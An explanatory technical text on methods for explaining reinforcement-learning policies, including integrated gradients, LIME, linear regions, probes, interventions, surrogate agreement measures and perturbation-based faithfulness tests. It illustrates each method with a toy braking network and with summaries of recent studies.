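Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for an image classifier. Control policies often lack an equivalent. In the braking example, (0,0) works because it means there is nothing to brake for. If the feature were the gap in metres, zero would mean a collision. It seems better to choose a baseline state that someone wants to compare against, as in "why did the car brake here and not in that state?"

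A feature that has the same value in the state and the baseline gets zero attribution, however the network uses it. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes this as a drawback of the all-zero baseline, because features at or near zero then get little or no attribution. With that baseline, both features get zero in the explanation for driving on in (0,0). The baseline (1,1) gives −0.5 to each feature, which correctly shows that the long gap and the slow closing both lowered the score.

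Integrated gradients can also be ambiguous for ReLU networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that methods of this kind are well defined when the gradient exists and is continuous, which ReLU networks don't guarantee. Suppose the engineer explains (0,1) with (1,0) as the baseline. G + C equals 1 along the whole line between them, so the line runs along a corner in z. Taking the gradient from one side gives attributions of −1 for G and 1 for C, and taking it from the other gives 0 for both. Both answers satisfy completeness. Changing the 1 inside h₂ to 0.99 would produce one answer and changing it to 1.01 would produce the other, without altering any action. Such lines should be rare when features are continuous, but they are easier to construct with binary features.

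The attributions also depend on the path, which need not be a straight line. A path that first raises G from 0 to 1 and then raises C gives all the credit to G. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that other paths still satisfy completeness and sensitivity but may treat symmetric features unequally. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats them equally. Shapley values, which average over all feature orders, also treat symmetric features equally.

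The two fair methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values, can disagree. If the score is the smaller of two features, with values 1 and 3 and baselines of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

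### LIME's local linear fit

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) needs no gradients. It samples states around the one to explain, queries the network on each, and fits a linear formula g to the scores. The fit minimises

Σₖ wₖ [f(xₖ) − g(xₖ)]²,

where the weight wₖ is larger for samples closer to the state. The coefficients of g are the explanation. KernelSHAP makes the same kind of fit with its own weights. Like SHAP, LIME began as a method for classifiers, and researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning, as Saulières recounts.

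Suppose LIME explains (1,1) from the four road states, and each feature that differs from (1,1) multiplies a sample's weight by a. For the braking network, each feature's coefficient is then a/(1 + a). This is 0.5 if all four states count equally (a = 1), but only 0.09 if a is 0.1. Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of neighbourhood as LIME's defining choice, and here reducing a from 1 to 0.1 moves the coefficients most of the way from the integrated gradients to the plain gradient. If LIME samples only states very close to (1,1), every score is 1 and both coefficients are zero. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise object that the samples are not guaranteed to leave a flat region.

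The fit can also be rough. With equal weights, the formula is 0.25 + 0.5G + 0.5C, which gives the right action in every state, but its score is always off by 0.25.

We can test what the methods distinguish by applying them to a network for the opposite rule, with score ReLU(G + C − 1). Of the four states, only (1,1) has a score above 0.5, so this car brakes only when the gap is short and closing fast. The table gives the value for each feature in (1,1).

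| Method | Brakes if either is 1 | Brakes only if both are 1 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | How fast does the score change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Integrated gradients from (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much of the score difference from the baseline comes from this feature? |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | What slope fits the score best over a wide neighbourhood? |
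| LIME, a = 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | What slope fits it best close to this state? |

Integrated gradients can't distinguish the two rules here. The gradient looked useless for the first rule, but it separates the two clearly because a slightly longer gap does lower the score for the second car. Like Shapley values, integrated gradients don't show whether one warning would have been enough, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out interactions between features. A later section covers tests of whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned.

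### Exact formulas, region by region

The zero gradient in (1,1) is part of an exact description of the network. A ReLU network computes a single linear formula wherever the same hidden units are active, because active units pass on their weighted sums unchanged and inactive units contribute nothing. Setting the weights of inactive units to zero and multiplying the resulting weight matrices gives the formula's coefficients, which are also the gradients.

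The braking network has three such regions:

- If G + C is below 0, neither unit is active and z = 0.
- If G + C is between 0 and 1, only h₁ is active and z = G + C.
- If G + C is above 1, both are active and z = 1.

The action changes at G + C = 0.5, in the middle of the second region, and stays the same across the border into the third. So a region can contain more than one action, unlike a leaf of an ordinary tree. Counting regions can make the policy seem more complicated than it is, since the whole rule here is "brake if G + C exceeds 0.5". If the output is a continuous action, such as brake pressure, the formula in each region is the control law there, and the network resembles a tree with a linear formula in each leaf.

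Each formula has only one coefficient per feature and a constant, but the list of conditions for using it can be much longer, because each hidden unit can add an inequality. In a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, up to 128 inequalities define a region. A reader who sees only the coefficients can't tell which inputs the formula applies to.

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) measured how many linear regions a policy passes through. They used reinforcement learning to train MLPs with 18 layouts, from 32 to 192 hidden units in one to four layers, on four simulated locomotion tasks. They then joined the successive states of an episode with straight lines and calculated every point where a hidden unit switched on or off.

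The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of hidden units and increased slightly with depth. During training on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, crossings along a fixed episode from the finished policy increased by only about 50%. Crossings were similarly dense along episodes of random actions, so the regions weren't concentrated in the states the policy visited. Using a smaller network is therefore probably the main way to reduce the work of describing a policy by its regions. A running gait also returns to earlier regions, so there are fewer different formulas than crossings.

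Cohan and colleagues also tested behaviour cloning on the running robot. For each of the 18 layouts, they recorded 500 episodes from a trained policy and trained a clone with the same layout to a similar return. The clones crossed far fewer regions than the policies they copied, and the density did not show the same general rise during training. One possible reason is that a clone sees the full range of states from the start, whereas the clumsy early episodes of reinforcement learning have a lasting effect on the network. But the clones also started from a different kind of random weights, and the experiment doesn't separate the two possible causes. The result is promising because it suggests that clones may be easier to describe region by region than the policies they copy, but it comes from a single task.

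### What a probe can find

A linear probe tests whether a layer's hidden units represent something a person would recognise, such as "both warnings at once". Formulas in terms of the inputs don't show this. The researcher records the units' activations in many states, then fits a linear formula that predicts the quantity of interest from those activations. If the formula predicts well on new states, the layer contains that information.

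In the braking network, a probe can detect "both warnings at once" perfectly, because h₂ is 1 in (1,1) and 0 in the other three states. A probe for the short gap alone is right in 90% of states. This isn't good evidence that the network represents the gap, because both hidden units depend only on the sum G + C and can't distinguish (1,0) from (0,1). The probe succeeds because the two features usually agree. Guessing G from C, without any network, would already be right 80% of the time, so a probe's score needs a baseline.

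*SleepWalking* (2026) used probes on a policy for a humanoid robot that walks without sensing the terrain ahead. An auxiliary decoder was trained with the policy to reconstruct facts about the robot and its surroundings from a shared layer, so a probe was bound to find them there. More interestingly, linear probes could still recover them from the second hidden layer of the policy head, directly before the output. The probes' outputs were closer to the decoder's reconstructions than to the true values, even where the two differed. This is consistent with the policy acting on its own estimates, but information can reach the last hidden layer without affecting the action.

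A probe's results also depend on the states used for probing. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examined recurrent agents, not MLPs, in tasks governed by a hidden automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Probes on the agents' own play found 106 automata whose state the agents had failed to represent. On random play, 102 of these failures remained and ten more appeared. The agents' own play had covered a narrower range of situations, which inflated the probes' scores. In one task, the score fell from 0.48 on the agents' own play to 0.26 on random play. A probe on a clone could score too high for the same reason if all its states come from careful driving.

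### Changing the hidden units

A probe shows that information is present in the hidden units. It doesn't explain how the model uses that information to produce an output, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. An intervention tests this use directly by changing the hidden units and observing the action.

If an engineer fixes h₂ at 0 in the braking network, the score becomes h₁, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 in the four states, and the car still brakes in the same three states. So h₂ is unnecessary for the action, although it perfectly signals "both warnings at once" and affects the score. The result also depends on the replacement value. Copying h₂ = 1 from (1,1) into (1,0) gives a score of 0, and the car drives on, although it normally brakes in both states. The network can never produce h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 together by itself, so this result is little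 evidence of how the car normally drives.

Probes and interventions can disagree badly in larger networks. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested probes and interventions on a toy transformer and on Llama-2-7B, a language model. Ordinary least squares gives each direction in the hidden layer a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the direction that barely varies dominates the probe. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

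In the toy transformer, the least-squares probe had about 40 times less decoding error than the ridge probe, but about 110 times more error when Emneby and colleagues used it to steer the output. In Llama, they moved the "birth year" direction from one person to another and checked whether the predicted decade followed. The error was 13.7 with the least-squares direction, the same as with no intervention. It was 7.1 with the ridge direction and 6.4 with a direction trained to steer the output. They chose the ridge penalty by its performance in the intervention test, so a penalty chosen for decoding accuracy may do worse. These are language-style models rather than policies, but the arithmetic of least squares is the same for an MLP.

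*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combines probes and interventions more thoroughly than any other study of a game policy. It examines a convolutional recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both were much more accurate than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed information that a probe couldn't easily extract from the board alone.

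They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Success rate over 200 levels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
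|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded about a third of the time in most cases, so success rates would have been hard to interpret without a control. The evidence that the agent uses these plans is strong for its own route and for the box's route in the third layer, but weaker for the box's route in the first layer.

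Another design tests separately whether part of a hidden state is enough and whether it is needed. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) copied the hidden state of a recurrent policy that had already adapted to its task into a new episode. The policy then typically converged in about 50 steps instead of 250. When the study kept only the dimensions that a correlation analysis ranked highest and randomised the rest, convergence still took about 50 steps. When it randomised the top dimensions and kept the rest, convergence took about 250 steps again.

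In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) intervened on the weights of ordinary MLP policies instead of the hidden units. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to navigate small grids, either past moving obstacles to a goal or to the correct one of two keys. They gave each unit a position and penalised long connections, which caused the networks to separate into modules. An algorithm then identified the modules from the weights and the correlations between units.

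To disable a module, they set all its parameters to −50 and ran the policy for 10,000 episodes. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. Some of this effect may be automatic. If a module includes the weights that feed the scores for "up" and "down", large negative values will suppress those actions whatever the hidden units represent. The failure rate in the obstacle tasks is more informative. The share of actions that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still produced sensible choices. They also tried reversing the signs of a module's parameters. In one network, successful up and down moves originally outnumbered failures by 37 to 1. Disabling the module reduced the ratio to 9 to 1, while reversing the signs made failures outnumber successes by 103 to 1. The module evidently helped determine the direction of a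 move as well as permitting it.

At the penalty where modules first appeared, the return fell by about 12% in the obstacle tasks and 0.8% in the key task, although the networks also had roughly 90% fewer parameters. Soligo and colleagues trained these networks to form modules, so the units of an ordinary clone may be much more entangled.

They also trained a policy for Pong, which formed a single sparse module. Its remaining connections showed that it relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, because that opponent follows the ball. The policy would be unreliable against an opponent that played differently. When they removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained the policy, performance dropped only slightly.

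## Agreement between a surrogate and the policy it explains

A surrogate can only explain a network if it copies the network well. The usual evidence is the agreement rate, which many papers call fidelity. If π is the policy, σ the surrogate and d(s) the probability of state s, the agreement rate is

A = Σ d(s) · 1[σ(s) = π(s)],

where the last term is 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. In practice, researchers record a sample of states and count the matches.

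### The states determine the score

Suppose a network computes the full braking rule (brake if G=1 or C=1), and its surrogate is a tree with one test, "brake if G=1". They disagree only when G=0 and C=1, where a long gap is closing fast, so the agreement rate depends only on how common that state is.

| States | Share of (0,1) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty road, 97% (0,0) | 1% | 99% |
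| Usual road | 10% | 90% |
| All four states equally likely | 25% | 75% |
| Only (1,0) and (0,1), equally likely | 50% | 50% |

Agreement should be measured on states from the network's driving if the network keeps driving and the tree only explains it. If the tree will replace the network, the states should come from the tree's driving, because its mistakes can lead to states the network never reaches. An agreement rate measured on one set of states may not hold on the other.

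If a policy samples its actions, agreement also depends on whether the surrogate is compared with the policy's most probable action or with the action it sampled. If the policy brakes with probability 0.6, a surrogate that always brakes matches the most probable action every time but the sampled action only 60% of the time.

### A surrogate that never brakes

Suppose a policy brakes in 5% of states. A surrogate that never brakes agrees with it in 95% of states but doesn't show when the policy brakes. Two other surrogates in the table below have the same agreement rate. One brakes whenever the policy does, but also in another 5% of states. The other brakes as often as the policy, but the policy brakes in only half of the states where this surrogate does.

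| Surrogate | Agreement | Recall, braking | Recall, driving on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Brakes twice as often as the policy | 95% | 100% | 94.7% | 0.64 |
| Brakes at the right moment half the time | 95% | 50% | 97.4% | 0.47 |

Per-action recall is how often the surrogate takes an action in the states where the policy takes it. The surrogate that never brakes has a recall of 0% for braking and 100% for the other action, so its average recall is only 50%.

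Cohen's kappa, originally a measure of agreement between human raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

Here Aₑ is the agreement the two policies would have if each took each action as often as it does now, but independently of the other. For the surrogate that never brakes, Aₑ is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ is 0. For the one that brakes too often, Aₑ is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, so κ is 0.09/0.14, or 0.64.

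Recall can also mislead on its own. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns logical rules from the recorded behaviour of agents, including a simulated car that crosses a junction by slowing down, speeding up or holding its speed. It scores the rules by "activation rate", which is how often the rules called for an action when the agent took it. This amounts to per-action recall. It can show that the rules capture when the car slows down but not when it speeds up. However, a rule that called for slowing down in every state would get a perfect activation rate for that action. A reader also needs the precision, which is how often the car slowed down when the rule called for it. The surrogate that brakes too often has 100% recall and 50% precision.

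Kappa and recall still depend on the choice of states, and neither takes account of how much a mistake costs.

### Fewer errors and a worse return

Bastani and colleagues included a theorem about how mistakes affect reward in their paper on VIPER, the tree-extraction method that gives more weight to critical states. They construct a task of T steps in which the teacher earns a reward of T, and compare a policy that always goes left with one that always goes right. The share of steps in which "always left" departs from the teacher shrinks in proportion to 1/T, yet it earns 0. "Always right" departs from the teacher in a share of steps that doesn't shrink as the task gets longer, yet it earns T − α, where α is a constant between 0 and 1. With T = 300, "always left" makes only a handful of errors and earns nothing, while "always right" makes many and earns over 299, so choosing between them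 by agreement rate would select "always left".

This can happen on an ordinary road, as the braking example shows. As before, wrongly driving on incurs a loss of 10 in (1,0) and 0.1 in (0,1). Suppose (1,0) makes up 1% of states and (0,1) makes up 10%. The tree "brake if C=1" is wrong only in (1,0), so it agrees with the full rule 99% of the time and has an average loss of 0.1 per state. "Brake if G=1" is wrong only in (0,1), so it agrees just 90% of the time, but its average loss is 0.01, a tenth of the first tree's.

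Bastani and colleagues also give the exact relation between errors and return. For each state the surrogate visits, subtract Q(s, σ(s)), the value of taking the surrogate's action and then following the teacher, from the teacher's value V(s). The average difference, multiplied by T, is the total return the surrogate loses. An engineer who has the teacher's Q-values can therefore weight each disagreement by the return it loses. This measure works well for a surrogate that will replace the network, but it is too lenient for an explanation, because a different but equally good action loses no return and still misdescribes the network.

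Similar agreement rates can also go with very different returns in different tasks. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal et al., 2020) trained soft trees and cascading trees to imitate hand-written controllers. On CartPole, partly hardened cascading trees matched 84% of the controller's actions and still earned the maximum return of 500. On LunarLander, soft trees of depth 4 matched 85% and averaged only 58, while soft trees of depth 7 matched 89% and averaged 194. The LunarLander returns varied a great deal, but a few points of agreement evidently matter more there, where a wrong action can crash the spacecraft, than in CartPole, where the next push can correct it.

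### Surrogates that outperform the policy

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) found that a surrogate can agree with its policy more often than another surrogate does, yet earn a lower return. They trained networks with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), recorded the states each network visited, and fitted a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to its actions. On LunarLander, the tree agreed with the DQN network in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while the logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned 198.4%.

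| LunarLander, return as a share of the network's | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

A surrogate that copied a network perfectly would earn the same return, apart from luck. A return of 198.4% is therefore evidence that logistic regression took different actions in states where the choice mattered. In the terms of Bastani and colleagues, these departures had a negative loss. The surrogate is useful to someone who wants a better lander, but because it lands well, it doesn't explain why the DQN network lands badly. Qian and colleagues count the DQN network among the weaker agents, and the simple form of logistic regression may have kept it from copying some of the network's mistakes.

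A surrogate that earns close to 100% of the network's return isn't necessarily a good copy either, since two policies can earn the same return in different ways. The percentage also depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. If a network earns 20 and its surrogate earns 40, the surrogate reaches 200%, but adding 100 to both returns would lower that to 117%.

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. This makes sense if the surrogate will fly the spacecraft. If it is meant to explain the network, agreement should be the main measure, reported with per-action recall, and return should be secondary.

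The results for linear regression have a simpler cause, which is that it predicts the number of the action and rounds it. On LunarLander, 1 means "fire left engine", 2 means "fire main engine" and 3 means "fire right engine". If the network's actions in similar states are split evenly between left and right, the surrogate predicts 2 and fires the main engine, which the network never did in those states. The problem is worse in RoadRunner, an Atari game with 18 actions, where linear regression kept almost none of the DQN and PPO networks' returns.

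Agreement is uninformative for A2C on the two Atari games, because the network took action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states of MsPacman and action 4 in all 278,159 recorded states of RoadRunner. Any surrogate fitted to one of these recordings always predicts the recorded action and agrees 100% of the time. The explanation "it always takes action 8" is correct for the MsPacman states, but the score can't distinguish a good method from a bad one. Kappa is undefined, because expected agreement is also 100% and the formula becomes 0/0. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative. Averaging them with the others would make every method look better.

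Qian and colleagues also cut the printed trees to depth three for readability, but they measured the agreement rates and returns on the full trees. The paper therefore gives no agreement rate for the printed trees, which a reader would use to work out an action.

### A forest that agrees less than a single tree

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a network with PPO to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching the connections between its parts. They then fitted a tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 much larger trees. The single tree chose the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, but the forest did so in only 63.3%. This is surprising because a forest can represent more complicated rules.

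They attribute this to noise in the training labels. For each state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities instead of recording the most probable one. They suggest that the forest blurred these inconsistent labels, while the small tree picked out the dominant actions.

It seems just as likely that the forest fitted the noise. If the network gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less probable one will make up at least two of the three draws about 35% of the time. A tree with 100 leaves has to pool many states, so most of these chance errors average out. The forest's trees have 954 leaves on average and can fit the labels of small groups of states. Training both models on the network's most probable action would show whether noise is responsible, and limiting the forest's trees to 100 leaves would help separate the two explanations.

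A baseline would also help in judging the tree's 78.3% agreement. The network can choose from 219 actions but mostly uses two of them. In the part of the tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds show, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and predicts action 147. If that share also holds for the test states, the other 10.4% of states can add at most 10.4 points to the tree's agreement, so the network's most probable action must be 147 in at least 68% of test states. A surrogate that always chose action 147 would agree at least that often, which is more than the forest does, and the tree's kappa would be at most about 0.45. This is only an estimate, because the drawing shows the top three of 18 levels and the leaf may branch further.

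The tree's choice was among the network's three most probable actions in 99.9% of states. This is a weak test when two actions dominate, because always choosing the same action might score almost as well.

When the models controlled the grid, the tree and the forest performed almost identically. Over 100 test episodes, the tree kept the grid running for a total of 472,802 steps and the forest for 472,804, compared with 388,372 for the network. Yet the tree and the forest must have disagreed in at least 15% of the test states, because their rates of agreement with the network differ by that much. Those states came from the network's operation under stress. In the states the two surrogates reached themselves, they probably took the same few actions. Both also outperformed the network, so the warning about LunarLander applies here too. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that part of the gain came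 from the surrogates always taking the same action in a given state, whereas the network sometimes drew a poor one at random.

### Scoring an explanation written in words

A sentence such as "I push left when the speed is low" has no agreement rate until someone turns it into a rule. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, do this automatically:

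1. Divide each feature into levels, such as "low" and "high".
2. For each action, group the states in which the policy took it and keep the conditions that occur often.
3. Write these conditions as text, using a fixed template.
4. Turn the text back into rules. If the same condition appears under two actions, choose the one the policy took more often under that condition.
5. If a state matches no condition, use the nearest one.

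The rules are scored by accuracy (their rate of agreement with the policy), recall, F1 (which combines recall with precision) and return. Two other measures are the number of conditions that appear under more than one action and the share of states that no condition covers.

The results for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, show why one score isn't enough. With two levels per feature, the rules had 87.9% accuracy but only 62.7% recall. Recall appears to be averaged over the three actions, so the rules may have missed one action almost completely. With five levels, recall rose to 91.6% and F1 rose from 60.9% to 86.9%. Accuracy rose only to 91.6%, and the return hardly changed, from −69.7 to −68.8 on a scale where −100 means failure, so these two scores gave little sign of the problem. The five-level explanation was also twice as long, with about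 16 conditions instead of 8.

Coverage matters because the text doesn't include the nearest-condition rule used as the fallback in step 5. On LunarLander, when Terra and colleagues divided each feature at its median, 27.6% of states matched no condition. Any agreement in those states comes from the fallback. Thresholds chosen to separate the actions reduced the uncovered share to 6.8% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. Reporting agreement separately for covered and uncovered states would give a fairer measure of the text.

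An older method in the same comparison, Autonomous Policy Explanation, produced no explanation for MountainCar or CartPole. At least one action had occurred with every combination of "low" and "high", so the method couldn't state a condition for that action.

### Rebuilding an agent from its explanation

A policy graph describes an agent as a network of simplified states, with the probability of each action and of each next state. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*, built such graphs for agents that balance a pole on a cart. They described each state with a few statements, such as "the pole is falling left" and "the cart is moving right". The graph can be used to answer questions such as "What will you do in this state?" To test the graph, they built a new agent that chooses each action by using the graph to answer this question.

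The first rebuilt agents often dropped the pole or ran off the track. Climent and colleagues traced these failures to missing vocabulary. A pole can lean to one side without falling further because the moving cart holds it there, and none of the ten original statements described this. With two more statements, the rebuilt agents kept the pole up for all 200 steps in 78.16% of runs, compared with 78.65% for the original agents. A person reading the explanations might never have noticed the omission, which is a strong reason to test an explanation by running it as a policy.

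In another test, the original and rebuilt agents shared control, with one of them chosen at random at every step. The combination succeeded in 72.95% of runs, compared with 5.54% when random actions replaced the rebuilt agent's. The rebuilt agent's actions are clearly compatible with the original's, but a competent controller with a different strategy might also have passed this test.

Across runs from the same starting situations, the correlation between the two agents' average cart movements was only 0.26. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph approximates the agent's general strategy but may not explain its behaviour in a particular run. The agents' nearly identical success rates are therefore little help in explaining why the cart moved left at a given moment.

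### Whether the same actions imply the same reasons

A surrogate may rely on the wrong features even if it has a high agreement rate and good recall for every action. On the usual road, "brake if G=1" and "brake if C=1" each agree with the full braking rule in 90% of states. The first wrongly suggests that the network ignores closing speed, and the second wrongly suggests that it ignores the gap. Since their agreement rates are equal, the rates give no reason to prefer either rule.

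If two features always go together, a surrogate can agree perfectly with the policy and still use a different feature. On a road where the gap is short (G) exactly when it is closing fast (C), the rules "G", "C", "G or C" and "G and C" agree in every state. When the scikit-learn library fits a tree, it breaks the tie between G and C at random, so a different seed can change the explanation without changing any action on that road.

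The power-grid surrogates may be a real example of this. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the states and records how much this affects the model. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree and the forest relied mainly on which parts of the grid were connected. An operator who read the tree as an account of the network would look at the wrong signals. Dmitruka and Freivalds note that operators think in terms of connections, so the tree may be easier to audit as a controller. They also warn that it may fail when familiar connections occur under different electrical conditions. The evidence is only suggestive, because permutation importance is hard to interpret when features are correlated, and connections affect line loads.

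If many different surrogates fit equally well, retraining should produce different explanations. Ding and colleagues tested this on LunarLander. Their demonstrator was a hand-written controller with known rules, which they converted into a tree. They trained several imitators in the same way on the same data, then measured the distance between the weights at the nodes of different trees.

| Average distance from an imitator to | another imitator | a random tree | the demonstrator |
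|---|---|---|---|
| Soft trees, depth 4 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Cascading trees, depth 2+2 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Cascading trees, depth 3+3 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The imitators were closer to one another than to random trees, but about as far from the demonstrator as from random trees. Some of their distance from the demonstrator may be harmless, since trees with different weights can compute the same function, as Trees A and B do with different tests.

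In a second experiment, Ding and colleagues trained three soft trees of depth 5, which matched 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8% of the demonstrator's actions. They calculated feature importance for all three trees on the same recorded episode by three methods, using the weights along the path, the same weights adjusted for confidence, and the gradient. The plots differed considerably between the trees under every method. This result is harder to dismiss than the first because the gradient depends only on the function a tree computes, so the gradient plots can't differ merely because the trees arrange the same function differently.

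Ding and colleagues conclude from these results, and from the losses caused by hardening, that imitation with trees is unsuitable for interpreting the original agent. That goes further than their evidence, which covers soft and cascading trees on two small tasks. On CartPole, the smallest cascading trees were very similar: their average distance from one another was 0.07, compared with 1.05 from random trees. But the results are a good reason to train several surrogates before reporting an explanation based on any one of them. If equally accurate trees put different features at the root, we can learn little about the network from the choice of root.

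Consistent results would not prove that the explanation is right, because all the surrogates may share the same gap in their data. A one-test tree fitted to a recording with (1,0) but without (0,1) will be "brake if G=1", however often an engineer retrains it. That tree will agree with the network in every recorded state but be wrong about closing speed.

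## Perturbation tests, and tests on models whose reasons are known

Perturbation tests check an attribution by changing the features it ranks highly, such as closing speed, and measuring how the network's output responds. Other tests apply an explanation method to a model whose reasons someone already knows, because they wrote the model or can read it.

### Three ways to score an attribution

Let s(x) be the policy's score for the explained action in state x. Each measure below compares s(x) with the score after some features are set to baseline values.

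A deletion curve resets the features one after another, starting with the largest attribution, and never restores them. If the ranking is good, the score falls early. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write the usual summary, the area over the perturbation curve, as an average drop:

AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] Σₖ [s(x) − s(xₖ)],

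where xₖ is the state with the top k features reset and k runs from 0 to L.

In the braking example, let s be 1 for braking and 0 for driving on, with (0,0) as the baseline. If an attribution for (0,1) ranks C first, the drops in s are 0, 1 and 1, averaging 0.67. If it ranks G first, they are 0, 0 and 1, averaging 0.33. The curve correctly gives the first ranking a higher score, because C=1 guarantees braking.

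Faithfulness correlation comes from Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It uses sets S of a fixed number of features and computes

corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, s(x) − s(x with S reset) ).

A value of 1 means that the drop in score is perfectly correlated with the summed attributions. With 20 features there are 15,504 sets of five, so Bhatt and colleagues draw a random sample of sets and accept that the estimate may be inaccurate. The faithfulness estimate is a similar metric that resets one feature at a time. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still selects it as a metric well suited to classifiers of tabular data.

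Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, treats the attributions as a prediction of how much the score will change:

INFD = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

Here I is a random vector of the amounts subtracted from each feature, and an infidelity of zero is perfect. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity. The formula uses only the explanation at x, so it can't show whether nearby states get similar explanations, although *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) treats a high infidelity as evidence about this.

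### Removing one feature at a time

In (1,1), the car still brakes if either G or C is reset alone, and stops braking only if both are reset. A test that resets one feature at a time therefore finds no effect from either.

The deletion curve has drops of 0, 0 and 1 whichever feature is removed first, so every ranking gets 0.33. Faithfulness correlation is undefined because the score changes don't vary at either set size: both sets of one feature give a change of zero, and there is only one set of two. In a policy with more features, sets of two or more would sometimes contain both G and C, so whether the test could detect them would depend on the set size.

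Infidelity does have a value, but it depends on what the engineer removes:

| Attribution for (G,C) | One feature removed | Both removed | All three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

When the engineer removes one feature at a time, the best attribution gives neither feature any credit. If the engineer only removes both together, giving all the credit to G is as good as sharing it. No attribution can reach zero in the last column, because the two contributions would each have to be 0 and also add up to 1. The best possible infidelity for this state is 0.11, so a reader who expected zero would blame the explanation for a limit that applies to every list of separate contributions.

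Some researchers also test attributions for completeness, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to have this property pass trivially. The attribution (1,0) also passes. A more useful check is the Minimal Deletion Set, which *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) lists as an alternative to deletion curves. It looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, which in (1,1) means resetting both features. This is the earlier contrastive explanation, with the new values taken from the baseline.

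### Measures that reverse each other's rankings

Two other measures apply to explanations that select a set of features instead of giving each feature a number. Comprehensiveness is the drop in score when the selected features are reset to the baseline, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when all the other features are reset instead, and a small drop is good. For the braking car in (1,1), the explanation "G=1" has a sufficiency of 0, which is perfect, but a comprehensiveness of 0, which is no better than selecting no features.

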